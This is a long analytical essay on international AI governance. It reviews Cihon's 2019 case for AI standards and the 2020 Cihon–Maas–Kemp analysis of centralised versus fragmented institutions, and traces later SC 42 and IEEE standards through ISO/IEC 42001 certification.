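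But Cihon admitted that ISO 14001 had not solved the larger environmental problems, and told readers to expect similarly partial success in AI. Certificate counts measure how many organisations adopted a standard, not how much pollution they prevented. Some certified firms may have had little left to change.

Safety standards are a closer precedent for AI. Functional safety means assessing what could go wrong in a system's operation and reducing each risk to a tolerable level. The general standard, IEC 61508, has led to versions for particular industries, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 61513 for nuclear power plants. An employee at a company developing self-driving cars told Cihon that every team there cited ISO 26262 in its safety strategy. He found no data on how many firms used the robot specification. None of these standards applied directly to cutting-edge research.

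### AI standards in early 2019

China and the United States, the two leading countries in AI, both wanted a say in AI standards. China's 2017 plan to lead several fields of AI by 2030 devoted considerable effort to standards, as DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018) described. A 2018 Chinese government white paper called for universal standards to keep AI safe. In February 2019, an American executive order made leadership in international technical standards a priority and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to draft a plan.

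The United States and China competed for control of SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, and reached an unusual compromise. The United States got the secretariat, an American employee of the Chinese company Huawei became chair, and the first meeting took place in Beijing.

SC 42 had made little progress by January 2019. One working group was drafting two standards, one on AI terminology and one on a framework for systems that use machine learning. A second, on trustworthiness, was preparing technical reports on bias, the robustness of neural networks, and trustworthiness in general. A third was collecting examples of how people use AI, and a fourth had taken over earlier work on big data.

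IEEE was further along. It had begun its P7000 series in 2016 and by 2019 had 14 projects in it, on subjects from children's data to the trustworthiness of news sources. Cihon singled out two as relevant to more advanced AI. P7001 would define measurable levels of transparency, and P7009 would set procedures for testing and certifying whether a system can fail safely. IEEE was also planning certificates for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias, but had not made clear whether outsiders would verify them.

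Although IEEE already had draft standards in early 2019, Cihon advised researchers to put more of their long-term effort into SC 42. He found government regulations that mandated ISO standards but none that mandated IEEE's. IEEE had not declared that it followed the WTO's principles until 2017, and nobody had tested the claim. It also had no experience with enforced standards, whereas ISO had several successes.

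Cihon classified 12 of the 17 then-current projects as network standards. The other five, which he classified as enforced standards, concerned data about children and employees, the ethics of nudging people's behaviour, fail-safe design, and IEEE's planned certificates. None set safety procedures for fundamental research.

The leading AI laboratories were mostly absent from this standards work. National standards bodies follow SC 42 through mirror committees, and anyone who wants to influence SC 42 would normally join one. Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee, and none sat on the British one. The IEEE groups had very few volunteers from such organisations, although Cihon based this finding on observing one group and interviewing the chair of another.

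### The warning from 5G

Cihon used mobile networks to illustrate what AI standards might become. Europe and the United States used incompatible systems for 3G. In 4G, the LTE standard faced competition before it dominated the world market. For 5G, companies and governments had reason to want one global standard from the start, because a single market makes equipment cheaper for everyone.

But a company with a patent on technology in the standard can earn a great deal from that patent. By one estimate, the American firm Qualcomm owned about 15 percent of 5G patents, and Chinese companies, led by Huawei, about 10 percent. Huawei also got a coding method it supported into part of the standard. When Broadcom, then based in Singapore, tried to buy Qualcomm, the American government committee that screens foreign investment opposed the purchase, fearing that it would let China expand its influence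 over 5G.

Cihon thought the United States had once seen China's participation in international standards as a way to reduce trade barriers, but had come to see it as a way for China to gain influence. He thought the newer view overlooked the shared benefit, since a common standard leaves everyone better off even if some gain more than others. He expected AI standards to become more political as markets grew, and urged researchers to get involved while there was still fairly little political conflict over them.

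The comparison with 5G has limits. Telecommunications had already been through several generations of standards, on which huge markets depended, and Cihon himself thought the incentives for a common standard might be larger in 5G than in AI. A standard for how a laboratory manages risk also offers fewer opportunities to earn money from patents. But everybody gains from agreeing on a network standard like 5G. If rivalry can disrupt that agreement, states may find it even harder to agree on enforced standards that slow down their own companies.

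He expected countries to take part anyway, since those that stay away may have to live with rules that suit their competitors. For example, American machine tool makers did not try to shape global standards and their industry declined, while German and Italian makers did try and their industries stayed strong. This comparison is suggestive, but many other things affect whether an industry survives.

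### The recommendations

Cihon's first recommendation was that leading AI laboratories learn how standards bodies work. Influencing these bodies takes technical expertise, money, timely information and knowledge of the institution. The laboratories had the expertise and money but lacked the information and institutional knowledge. Some large companies already had staff who dealt with standards for their products, and could put those staff in touch with their research teams.

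He also wanted researchers to take part in standards work already under way. In the United States, joining the mirror committee cost several hundred to several thousand dollars a year, depending on the applicant's organisation. An international association such as the Partnership on AI could become a liaison to SC 42. Liaisons can propose standards, comment on drafts and nominate experts, but they cannot vote on the final text.

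A group could instead write a standard on its own and submit it later. Bell Laboratories developed the C programming language, and Adobe the PDF format, before ISO made them standards. Approved organisations can put finished specifications to a vote of the national bodies in ISO and IEC's joint committee, which had accepted more than a hundred by 2019. This route lets a small group work quickly, but a powerful company can exploit it. Microsoft placed its experts on several national committees while seeking approval for its Open XML document format.

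The third recommendation called for more research on what AI standards should contain and how standards spread. Cihon wanted a plan for each important standard to identify who might adopt it first and which policies could help it spread. Researchers could ignore subjects where companies and governments already had good reasons to act, such as self-driving car safety, and concentrate on those that others would neglect.

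Finally, Cihon proposed using standards to change the culture of AI development. A company that adopts an international standard accepts that outsiders have a stake in how it works, and staff who follow the procedures every day may come to treat them as normal. Software could help, for instance by requiring researchers to record the risks and their plans for reducing them before they can train a model. It is an open question whether people would think harder about safety or just learn to fill in the form, and Cihon had no evidence from AI on this.

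### Two prototype standards

The more ambitious of Cihon's two examples was a process standard for safety. Its simplest form would be a checklist that researchers complete before starting a project. They would write down exactly what the system is supposed to do, what they have done to make it robust, and how they will monitor and control it. The checklist follows a division of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance that DeepMind's safety team proposed in 2018.

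A fuller version would be a family of standards. One would sort projects into tiers of risk, as functional safety standards do, and another would set out the precautions for each tier. Others would cover certification and monitoring. In the strictest form, an independent body would certify laboratories and verify their claims, perhaps by monitoring researchers' use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time. Cihon recognised that such enforcement would be new, and suggested testing the ideas elsewhere before taking them to SC 42.

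His other prototype would measure the capabilities of AI systems the same way everywhere. Researchers already had tests for particular skills, such as ImageNet for recognising images and GLUE, a set of nine tasks, for understanding language. But they chose these tests informally, and a good score on one is weak evidence of a system's general abilities. An international standard could bring such tests into a broader framework and give governments a common basis for agreements. ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions play a similar role in climate policy.

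The two prototypes depend on each other, because a laboratory would struggle to assign a project to the right risk tier without a way to judge how capable the system might be. Cihon accepted that the measurement standard would have to wait for basic research on how to measure intelligence. In 2019, the stricter tiers of the safety standard therefore had no agreed measure to build on. Governments later pursued shared testing methods through their AI safety institutes.

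### Who would enforce a standard for basic research?

Cihon conceded that markets would not produce safety standards for basic research, and that such standards had no precedent. The further an activity is from a sale, the harder it is to reward good practice. The concession is serious because he wanted standards to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and some of those risks could arise in the laboratory before there is anything to sell.

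Most of the ways to make voluntary standards binding depend on a product. Trade law does not cover basic research. Public buyers and multinational companies can set conditions for their suppliers, but this gives them no leverage over a laboratory that is not yet selling anything. Liability normally begins when someone is harmed, which may be too late for the worst accidents. National law could cover research directly, but the argument for international standards began with the fear that governments would avoid strict rules to attract AI companies.

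A certificate works only if outsiders value it and can expose false claims to it. Few outsiders would value a certificate for safe research, and few could tell whether a laboratory deserved it.

Cihon had a partial answer to each problem. Advocates could reward responsible laboratories with a better public image and easier access to talented researchers, which would matter to companies competing for a small number of specialists. Funding agencies and journals could add the conditions that Wallach and Marchant had proposed, although these would have little effect on a company that funds its own research and does not publish it. Monitoring computing hardware would make cheating easier to detect, at least for projects that need a lot of it. But ISO and IEC do not inspect laboratories, so someone else would need access to the hardware and the authority to act on what they found.

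The remaining option is what Cihon called a concerted effort by the AI community. Such an effort could produce a good text, since a few committed experts can achieve a lot on a committee, but getting every laboratory to follow it would be harder. The most careful laboratories would probably adopt it first and accept its burdens, giving an advantage to less careful ones that stayed out. AI companies later made safety commitments at international summits, but voluntary commitments have the same weakness unless someone checks that companies keep them.

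The distance between research and the market can also shrink. If a company sells access to a model soon after training it, customers can ask how the company trained it, and a regulator can require an answer as a condition of sale. The ordinary routes would then reach much of what Cihon classed as research, but not a model that the company keeps for its own use.

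## The 2020 analysis of centralised and fragmented governance

ISO and IEC can write rules for AI laboratories but have no power to inspect them, so a strict safety standard would need another institution to enforce it. In 2019, Cihon left the design of that institution to others. The following year, he worked with Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp on part of that problem, asking whether international AI governance should be centralised in one organisation or stay spread over many.

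Cihon and colleagues presented their analysis at a conference on AI, ethics and society in New York in February 2020. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) then reworked it as *Fragmentation and the Future*, published in the journal *Global Policy* (volume 11, issue 5) that December. Both versions weigh the same six considerations and reach the same two conclusions, but the journal version also applies the trade-offs to machines that could outperform people at every task.

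In 2019, all three had signed the submission that asked a UN panel for a dedicated UN regime on AI. In the 2020 analysis, they examined what the history of international institutions suggested about whether to centralise AI governance.

One objection to centralisation was that AI is too varied for any single body to govern. Cihon and colleagues answered that energy and the environment also have blurred boundaries, yet many countries have a ministry for each. A central AI body could also be limited to part of the field, such as high-risk uses like cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons, or inputs like large computing facilities. Cihon and colleagues declined to choose among these designs and discussed centralisation in the abstract.

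| Consideration | Direction | Main historical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | For centralisation | WTO, hydrofluorocarbons |
| Efficiency and participation | For centralisation | Environmental treaties |
| Slowness and brittleness | Against | Trade rounds, International Labour Organization |
| Breadth versus depth | Against | Paris Agreement |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Intellectual property, landmines |
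| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Growth of the WTO out of earlier trade agreements |

### Political power

An organisation that holds the rules and expertise on a subject has influence over its members and over other organisations. Cihon and colleagues' main example is the WTO. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions, and sometimes even discussing them, for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. This "chilling effect" is good evidence of the WTO's power because the WTO did not have to act to produce it.

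In environmental policy, by contrast, the bodies that run the many treaties have no duty to defer to the UN Environment Programme where their work overlaps. This has led to disputes over jurisdiction and occasionally to contradictory policies. The best-known contradiction involves hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and HFCs replaced many of these in cooling equipment, as IISD's *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force, Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming* (2019) explains. But HFCs are potent greenhouse gases, so the treaty was encouraging a cause of global warming.

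The parties to the Protocol eventually corrected this in the Kigali Amendment. Cihon and colleagues date the amendment to 2015, but the parties adopted it on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019, according to UNEP's *Kigali Story*. It commits all countries to cut HFCs by more than 80 percent over 30 years. The 197 parties reached this compromise after seven years of negotiations, according to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2016). Developed countries were to start reducing their HFC use by 2019, and developing countries were to freeze theirs later.

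The wrong year does not affect the argument, but the case supports centralisation less than it first appears to. The parties to the ozone treaty fixed the problem themselves, without any authority above both the ozone and climate regimes. Such an authority might have noticed the conflict earlier, but it would still have needed the consent of much the same countries, and they would still have disagreed about who should cut first.

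The chilling effect is only partly an argument for central power, because the WTO deterred environmental negotiators from using tools they saw as useful. A central AI body focused mainly on trade or innovation could discourage safety rules elsewhere in the same way.

There is also some doubt about where centralised institutions get their power. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO had the express support of the United States, and Cihon and colleagues conceded that these institutions may simply have given state power an institutional form. The WTO's reliance on US support was evident in December 2019, shortly before their conference, when its appeals body lost the ability to hear new cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

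A more modest version of the argument holds despite these doubts. Forecasts of AI progress are of little use to people who can't act on them. The UN's Internet Governance Forum, for example, discusses problems that cut across many organisations, but it has no mandate even to consolidate principles, let alone negotiate agreements. Cihon and colleagues thought a body with both a forecasting unit and authority could respond to AI problems earlier.

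### Efficiency and participation

A single organisation needs one secretariat and one reporting system. If ten organisations divide the same work, each pays for its own, and governments have to send people to all ten. Scholars of environmental law call the result treaty congestion. Hundreds of agreements, some overlapping, create travel, monitoring and reporting costs that countries with small foreign ministries can least afford.

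Cihon and colleagues saw the same thing beginning in AI. Organisations were each paying for machine learning experts, who were in high demand, and simultaneous meetings around the world were a burden for civil society groups. A large AI company can send staff to every meeting and offer its expertise. If its critics can afford to attend only two meetings out of ten, the company's view goes unchallenged at the other eight, and regulators are more likely to end up serving the industry they are supposed to oversee.

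The savings, however, depend on the old bodies giving up their work. If they don't, a new central organisation adds another secretariat and more meetings. Roberts and colleagues raised a related worry in 2024, that new AI institutions could fragment the field further and weaken everyone's authority. They agreed that groups with little money would struggle to follow many forums, but thought a decentralised system could include a wider range of views from outside government. A central forum that is inexpensive to attend doesn't help a campaign group if only states may speak there.

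### Slowness and brittleness

Central institutions take a long time to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and about seven more to enter into force, from December 1997 to February 2005, though Cihon and colleagues count eight. Their other evidence comes from two rounds of tariff negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO. The last three rows of this table are calculated from their figures.

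| | 1947 negotiations | Uruguay Round, from 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 19 | 125 |
| Length | 8 months | 91 months |
| Tariff cut | 26% | 38% |
| Tariff cut per month | 3.25 points | 0.42 points |
| Pairs of parties | 171 | 7,750 |
| Pairs of parties per month | 21 | 85 |

Measured by tariff cut per month, the 1947 negotiations were nearly eight times as fast as the Uruguay Round. But a trade agreement is worth more when it covers more trading relationships, and the Uruguay Round's 125 parties made 7,750 possible pairs. Measured by pairs per month, the Uruguay Round was about four times as fast. Neither measure is obviously the right one. Tariff cuts also don't measure the Uruguay Round's other results, which included rules on services and intellectual property and the creation of the WTO.

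The comparison makes it plausible that a negotiation takes longer when it has more members and more at stake, which is how Cihon and colleagues used it. But it covers only two rounds, almost 40 years apart, so it cannot separate the effect of size from everything else that changed. It also does not show whether centralised governance is slower than fragmented governance, because both rounds took place in one central forum. Showing that would require knowing how long 125 countries would have taken to reach the same result through several smaller forums. A central AI body might still be quick if it had few members.

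Such negotiations tend to be harder for AI because a few states have much more at stake in the technology than the rest, and companies know more about it than most governments do. During the talks, the leading developers can also establish practices that later rules will have to accept. Smaller, informal groups of like-minded states may therefore act sooner. *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Maas, 2024) added the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957. It took about a decade to assume a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons, and its verification powers did not grow significantly until 1997.

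Brittleness is a separate problem that starts once the institution exists. The features that keep an organisation stable can also stop it from adapting. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its membership and rule-making in the 1990s. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues cited the World Health Organization, which was accused of undue corporate influence over its response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic. They admitted that many small bodies can be vulnerable too, because powerful companies and states are the ones with the resources to take part in all of them.

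They also argued that the failure of a centralised institution does more damage. If a flagship AI institution failed in public, governments might lose confidence in later and better proposals, and one that survived without achieving anything could block its own replacement. A decentralised system fails in the same way only if all of its parts fail at once.

Suppose five bodies each have an independent 30 percent chance of failing. The chance that all five fail is only about 0.2 percent, but the chance that at least one fails is 83 percent. If each body covers a different danger, any failure leaves a danger uncovered. The failures probably wouldn't be independent, since a serious quarrel between the United States and China could paralyse several bodies at once.

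Cihon and colleagues counted brittleness against centralisation in their summary, but wrote that it depends far more on an institution's design than on whether the institution is centralised. A treaty can require its members to renegotiate it periodically, or contain sunset clauses, under which rules expire unless members renew them. It can state general principles instead of detailed technical limits, or let members add new parts later. It is harder to design around the objection that centralised institutions are slow to start.

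### Breadth versus depth

States negotiating an agreement usually have to choose between many members and strict rules. This trade-off is worst for a central body, because its supporters want both.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 shows one way around this problem. A treaty with strong legal obligations would have needed the approval of the US Senate, which negotiators expected it to refuse. They settled on a system with few legal obligations, in which countries make pledges and review one another's progress, because the president could join it without the Senate. Cihon and colleagues point out that every country therefore got a weaker agreement for the sake of one member, whose participation proved temporary.

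They thought a decentralised approach might work better with powerful states, which could join some efforts while refusing others. Some scholars credit the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate with getting around the deadlock in the UN climate talks. The partnership obtained commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind, but those commitments were voluntary.

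One proposal for military AI was to write separate treaties on how to test autonomous weapons, who is liable for them and when armies may use them. This is a critical-mass approach, in which enough states go ahead on each subject without waiting for the rest. For example, one power might accept rules on testing and liability, a second rules on testing and use, and a third only rules on testing. None of them would join a treaty that covered all three subjects, but they would all join a separate treaty on testing.

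In this example, however, only one power would accept liability rules and only one would accept limits on use, so the treaties that constrain armies most would have too few members to matter. With separate treaties, states also lose the chance to bargain across subjects, accepting a rule they dislike in return for one they want.

The best reply to the dilemma is that institutions change over time. Cihon and colleagues noted that the successful regimes on trade and the ozone layer gained members and tightened their rules. An AI body could start small and strict and then add members, or start broad and weak and then tighten its rules. The dilemma is therefore a stronger argument against founding a complete institution in one step than against having a central institution. The early form still matters, because later agreements tend to copy it. The Kyoto Protocol took its use of targets and timetables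 from the Montreal Protocol, which had taken it from an earlier convention on air pollution.

### Forum shopping

Cihon and colleagues described four ways of forum shopping: moving an issue to another body, abandoning a body, creating a new one, or working in several at once to make them compete. A government may do this to gain influence. It may also move an issue to a powerless forum so that voters at home think the government is acting.

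Richer states usually win disputes over which international body should handle an issue, as they did with intellectual property. Developing countries wanted to discuss it at the UN Conference on Trade and Development. Richer states tried to move it to the World Intellectual Property Organization, and then got it into the WTO over developing countries' protests. According to Cihon and colleagues, the United States has led most of the successful attempts to move an issue in this way.

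The landmine ban is an example on the other side. When talks on a ban stalled under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, campaigners and sympathetic governments agreed the Ottawa Treaty outside it. By 2019 some opponents of autonomous weapons, frustrated by slow talks under the same convention, were threatening to do the same. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the United States, Russia and China never joined the Ottawa Treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons would achieve less without the countries best able to build them.

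Companies can also choose which forums to take part in. Leading AI firms sent representatives to the OECD's expert group but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. Roberts and colleagues later made a similar point about technical standards, where companies can choose among ISO/IEC, IEEE, and the International Telecommunication Union.

Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body might deter forum shopping, but left open whether that would improve the results overall. In their own intellectual property case, the richer states moved the subject into the WTO, the most centralised body in the discussion, whose rules carried weight. A powerful central institution can therefore attract forum shoppers as well as deter them. It would deter them only if its members could not easily leave or take an issue elsewhere, and a powerful state is unlikely to agree to that in advance.

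### Policy coordination

A central body can prevent contradictory mandates and give governments an obvious place to settle their differences. But separate bodies can coordinate too. Several international organisations have tried to reduce greenhouse gas emissions within their own fields, often because the members of the UN climate convention asked them to.

Such coordination can even end in a central body. Cihon and colleagues described how GATT and many regional, bilateral and sectoral trade treaties came together in the WTO after decades of forum shopping and inaction. This example may overstate how well fragmented institutions can organise themselves, because the WTO grew out of an arrangement that was partly central from the start. GATT had been a common framework since 1947 and already required members to treat one another equally.

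Some supporters of polycentric governance, which Ostrom defended, describe the variety of bodies as a market of institutions, in which an invisible hand assigns each task to the body best suited to it. Cihon and colleagues doubted that such a market would work well for AI. A market works badly when every seller has to please one large buyer, and great powers are nearly in that buyer's position when they choose among forums. A few countries and companies also have most of the computing power and expertise.

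AI issues are also connected through their inputs. A limit on computing power would affect medical research, commercial chatbots and weapons, so separate bodies for health, trade and defence could not each set their own limit without affecting the others. This is perhaps the best AI-specific argument for central coordination, although it supports a central body for computing power more clearly than one for all AI issues.

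### The two conclusions

Cihon and colleagues first concluded that the result of centralisation would depend on the exact design of the central institution. A well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could be an improvement. But governments might commit themselves to a bad design that they could not easily change, which Cihon and colleagues considered worse than fragmentation. They thought a well-designed framework organisation, able to add separate agreements over time, might be desirable, but urged caution about creating one.

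This warning follows from the points about brittleness. Governments can ignore a small forum that fails or start another, but a central one that fails may still hold the mandate, the budget and the attention of ministers, which makes a mistake harder to undo. This argument assumes that governments would keep deferring to an institution that does not work, and their readiness to shop for other forums suggests that they might not.

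The second conclusion was that fragmentation would probably persist for the time being, and that someone should monitor whether the existing bodies were organising themselves or were inadequate. Klein and Patrick (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, similarly predicted a regime complex of several institutions rather than a single solution.

### The monitoring proposal

Cihon and colleagues suggested watching three things, which they called conflict, coordination and catalyst. Conflict is how far the principles and rules of different bodies contradict or undermine one another. Coordination covers the steps the bodies take to work together, such as joint projects and formal liaisons, and whether their rules reinforce each other. Catalyst refers to whether the bodies are filling gaps on their own initiative. One such gap in 2020 was cyberwarfare with AI, which international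 law did not clearly cover.

They proposed three methods, the simplest of which was to survey experts and the people who work in these organisations. Another, network analysis, would map which bodies cite one another. Two groups of documents that rarely cited each other would suggest two separate camps, while a body that all the others cited would be a natural coordinator.

The remaining method was to compare statements and meeting minutes using software that analyses language. One such technique, called entailment, tests whether one sentence follows from another. If one body required developers to show their training data to regulators and another forbade governments from demanding it, the software should flag a contradiction.

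Comparing texts would have worked less well for most of what international bodies had written about AI by then. Broad principles rarely contradict each other, because each government can interpret them as it likes, as China and the European Union did with fairness. The wording would not have shown these differences. The surveys could have shown how governments apply the principles, so they were probably the most important part.

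Cihon and colleagues named two candidates to review the results: the OECD's AI Policy Observatory and the UN System Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of UN organisations. Regular reviews would inform a democratic discussion about whether to centralise further. Both candidates had the staff and contacts for this work, but both were part of the system under review. The OECD, for example, would have had to judge whether its own principles conflicted with those of others.

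The proposal also did not specify how much conflict would be too much, or how long a gap could last before governments should conclude that the existing bodies had failed. Without a test agreed in advance, supporters and opponents of a central body could interpret the same results in their own favour. The three questions are still useful as a checklist, and a later section applies them to the institutions of 2025 and 2026.

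### High-level machine intelligence

In the journal version, Cihon and colleagues apply the trade-offs to a test case, the possible development of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The term comes from a survey of AI researchers and means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The conference version already contains most of the links between HLMI and the six considerations.

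Some of these links favour a central body. HLMI had no clear coverage in international law, so a new organisation would not take over an existing one's responsibilities. In the conference version, Cihon and colleagues listed HLMI among the high-risk subjects that a central body could take on without governing all of AI. They also worried that forum shopping could delay or weaken rules on HLMI when time was short. A body that forecast AI progress and had the authority to act would be most valuable here, since waiting for harm to appear would be unsafe.

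But HLMI also makes brittleness more dangerous, because it could change the risks so quickly that an older institution's mandate no longer fits them. A treaty written for autonomous weapons or biased software might be useless for governing a system that could replace most human labour. The countries closest to building HLMI would also have the most to lose from strict limits, which worsens the trade-off between broad participation and strict rules.

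The small number of leading developers may ease that dilemma. Roberts and colleagues thought an agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the key risks of AI, because those three held so much of the capacity to build and regulate it. A body with three members would avoid the slowness of a trade round with 125, but Roberts and colleagues found little consensus among the three on what policies were needed.

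The advice to watch and wait is weakest for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Trade governance took almost half a century to get from GATT to the WTO. If HLMI could arrive sooner than governments could found a central institution, they would have to decide whether to found one before monitoring had settled the question. Maas later described this as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people at first know too little about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they know more, it is too widespread and too many interests depend on it.

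History has examples of both mistakes. Maas noted that the failure of a 1940s American plan for international control of nuclear technology delayed effective rules for decades. In the 1960s and 1970s, international lawyers debated a global regime for weather control, a technology that never became important.

### How much the method can support

The historical cases are illustrations, and Cihon and colleagues did not explain how they chose them. Trade appears under four of the six headings, as the evidence that central bodies are powerful, that they negotiate slowly, that strong states win at forum shopping, and that scattered treaties can merge. Because all four points rely on the history of trade, they are weaker evidence than cases from four separate regimes would be. None of the cases in the conference version's summary table concerns nuclear technology, where an international agency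 inspects facilities and where, as in AI, a few states had a large lead.

The six considerations also have no weights. Two favour centralisation, two oppose it and two depend on design, so a simple count is a tie. Giving political power twice the weight of any other consideration would favour centralisation, and giving slowness that weight would favour fragmentation. A government using the list therefore has to decide how much each consideration matters.

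Roberts and colleagues drew on the journal version for the brittleness of central bodies, the adaptability of decentralised ones and the burden of attending many forums, and added a judgement about what was politically possible and would be seen as legitimate. They thought a central AI body would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work, and concluded that states should strengthen the links between existing institutions. Someone who considered those powers indispensable could accept all six considerations and reach the opposite conclusion.

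Leaving the design open was reasonable in 2020, when there were few detailed proposals to compare, but it limited what the analysis could establish. By the paper's own account, the two considerations on forum shopping and coordination depend on design, and so does brittleness. Later work supplied some of the missing detail. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) examined specific bodies, such as an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set international standards for the most advanced models. It suggested that this organization might struggle to write reliable standards while AI progressed so fast, and to get states to adopt them without a consensus on the risks. Both difficulties are familiar from the 2020 list, but tying them to a particular institution gives its designers specific problems to try to solve.

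Cihon and colleagues themselves raised the most serious limit of their analysis, which is that the obstacle to governing AI may be geopolitical and have little to do with how institutions are arranged. States with a technological lead have broadly opposed both a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare, and a central body would not change their interests. It could even make things worse by using up political attention and moving discussions away from more experienced organisations.

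If that is right, it weakens the case for both centralised and fragmented governance, because the leading states could stop a central body from gaining power or scattered bodies from coordinating. The choice of structure would still affect costs, speed and whose views are heard, but those effects matter most once states have some will to cooperate.

### How Maas developed the framework

Maas took the analysis further in *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change* (2021), a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, submitted in September 2020 and presented the following April. The thesis examines how new uses of AI put pressure on existing rules, and how AI could change international law itself, for example by helping to monitor treaties or giving states new ways to contest them. It also examines regime complexity, the subject of the work with Cihon and Kemp.

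The thesis replaces the choice between one body and many with five steps for studying any AI regime:

1. Ask where the regime comes from and whether it has the political foundations to survive.
2. Map its institutions and how they are connected.
3. Follow how they change over time, towards integration or further fragmentation.
4. Assess the effects of that structure.
5. Look for ways to keep the regime effective, resilient and coherent.

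The considerations from 2020 fall mainly under the fourth step. The first step covers the political conditions that the 2020 analysis discussed mostly in its closing pages. The last step is useful even if centralisation never happens, because it concerns how to improve the existing system. About two years after submitting the thesis, Maas judged that most of its analysis had held up at least fairly well.

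Maas's 2024 slides kept the same six considerations, with the same directions, but placed them between two other choices. Governments would first decide whether they needed a new institution, and if they wanted a single central one, they would then decide what it should do. Maas listed seven models for such an institution, from a body that builds scientific consensus to one that enforces restrictions. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) also explored a framework convention on AI. Such conventions set out general commitments first and leave the details to later protocols, much like the flexible framework organisation that the 2020 analysis had raised as a possibility.

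Maas had moved away from neutrality by the time his thesis became a book. Rayón-Viña (2026) reports in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* that Maas treats a polycentric system as the more realistic prospect and also defends it as more flexible and better able to keep up with AI. Maas wrote in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book* that governance can be effective without a central, worldwide treaty, and that political conditions for governing technology have often shifted suddenly.

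Rayón-Viña found the framework solid but thought it gave too little attention to who gains and loses from each reform. In particular, the book contains less about why those who profit from secrecy or rapid change would accept limits on themselves.

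## What became of AI standards, 2019 to 2026

Standards committees kept drafting while scholars debated whether AI governance needed a central body. SC 42 and IEEE have since published most of the drafts that Cihon identified as important in 2019, and the European Union has passed a law that relies on standards of this kind.

### The drafts of 2019

| Project in early 2019 | What came of it |
|---|---|
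| SC 42: terminology | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) |
| SC 42: framework for machine learning systems | ISO/IEC 23053 (2022) |
| SC 42: reports on trustworthiness, bias and robustness | Three technical reports (2020 and 2021) |
| IEEE P7000: ethical concerns in system design | IEEE 7000 (2021) |
| IEEE P7001: transparency | IEEE 7001 (2021) |
| IEEE P7009: fail-safe design | IEEE 7009 (2024) |

SC 42 published its first two AI standards a little over four years after its first meeting, close to the four years Cihon had given as normal. IEEE authorised P7009, the draft he thought most relevant to advanced AI, in 2017 and took seven years to finish it. OpenAI released its first four generations of GPT models in that time.

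IEEE 7001 does roughly what Cihon had hoped. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, a low level means good documentation, a middle level means the system can explain what it has just done, and a higher level means it can also explain what it would do in another situation. The standard only defines the levels, so a developer or buyer still has to choose one. It also fits robots better than language models, which can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how they reached an answer.

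Fail-safe design has a similar problem. A robot arm can stop when something goes wrong, but stopping a chatbot does not retract dangerous instructions it has already given someone.

IEEE 7000 is an early success for Cihon's advice to develop some standards independently and transfer them later. ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The standard describes how to bring ethical concerns into system design but doesn't require any particular answer to them.

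### ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42's best-known standard did not appear on the 2019 list. ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023, is the first international standard for AI management systems, according to EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*. A management system here means the policies, responsibilities and routine checks through which an organisation controls its work. To meet the standard, an organisation has to take these steps:

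1. Decide which of its AI activities the system covers, and whose interests they affect.
2. Adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for it.
3. Assess the risks and choose how to treat them, using a list of 38 reference controls. It must explain in writing which controls it applies and which it leaves out.
4. Assess what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and society.
5. Monitor the results, audit itself, report to senior management and correct what went wrong.

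Other SC 42 standards give more detailed guidance. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* recommends ISO/IEC 23894 for designing the risk process and ISO/IEC 42005 for the impact assessments. A company already certified for quality management or information security can combine the management systems, because their standards share many clauses.

An outside auditor examines the organisation in two stages, as for the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year, according to AI CERTs. In July 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for certifiers. It builds on a general standard for certification bodies and is meant to ensure that auditors are competent to assess AI organisations (ISO, 2025).

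Some large developers got their certificates from auditors who worked under the general rules, before the specific ones for AI existed. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first yearly audit a year later with no findings. Anthropic followed in January 2025, and AI CERTs also names Google Cloud and Microsoft among the holders.

Companies seek certification for much the same reasons Cihon predicted. AI CERTs reports that cloud customers ask new suppliers for proof of compliance, and that companies mostly want to stand out in competitive bids. Consultants also have an interest in the standard's success. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026), for example, presents the standard's benefits and explains how to get certified.

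The demand for certificates comes from people buying a product, and the certificates reflect this. AWS announced one covering Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and three other services. Customers could learn from it how Amazon manages those services, but less about how developers had trained the models on Bedrock.

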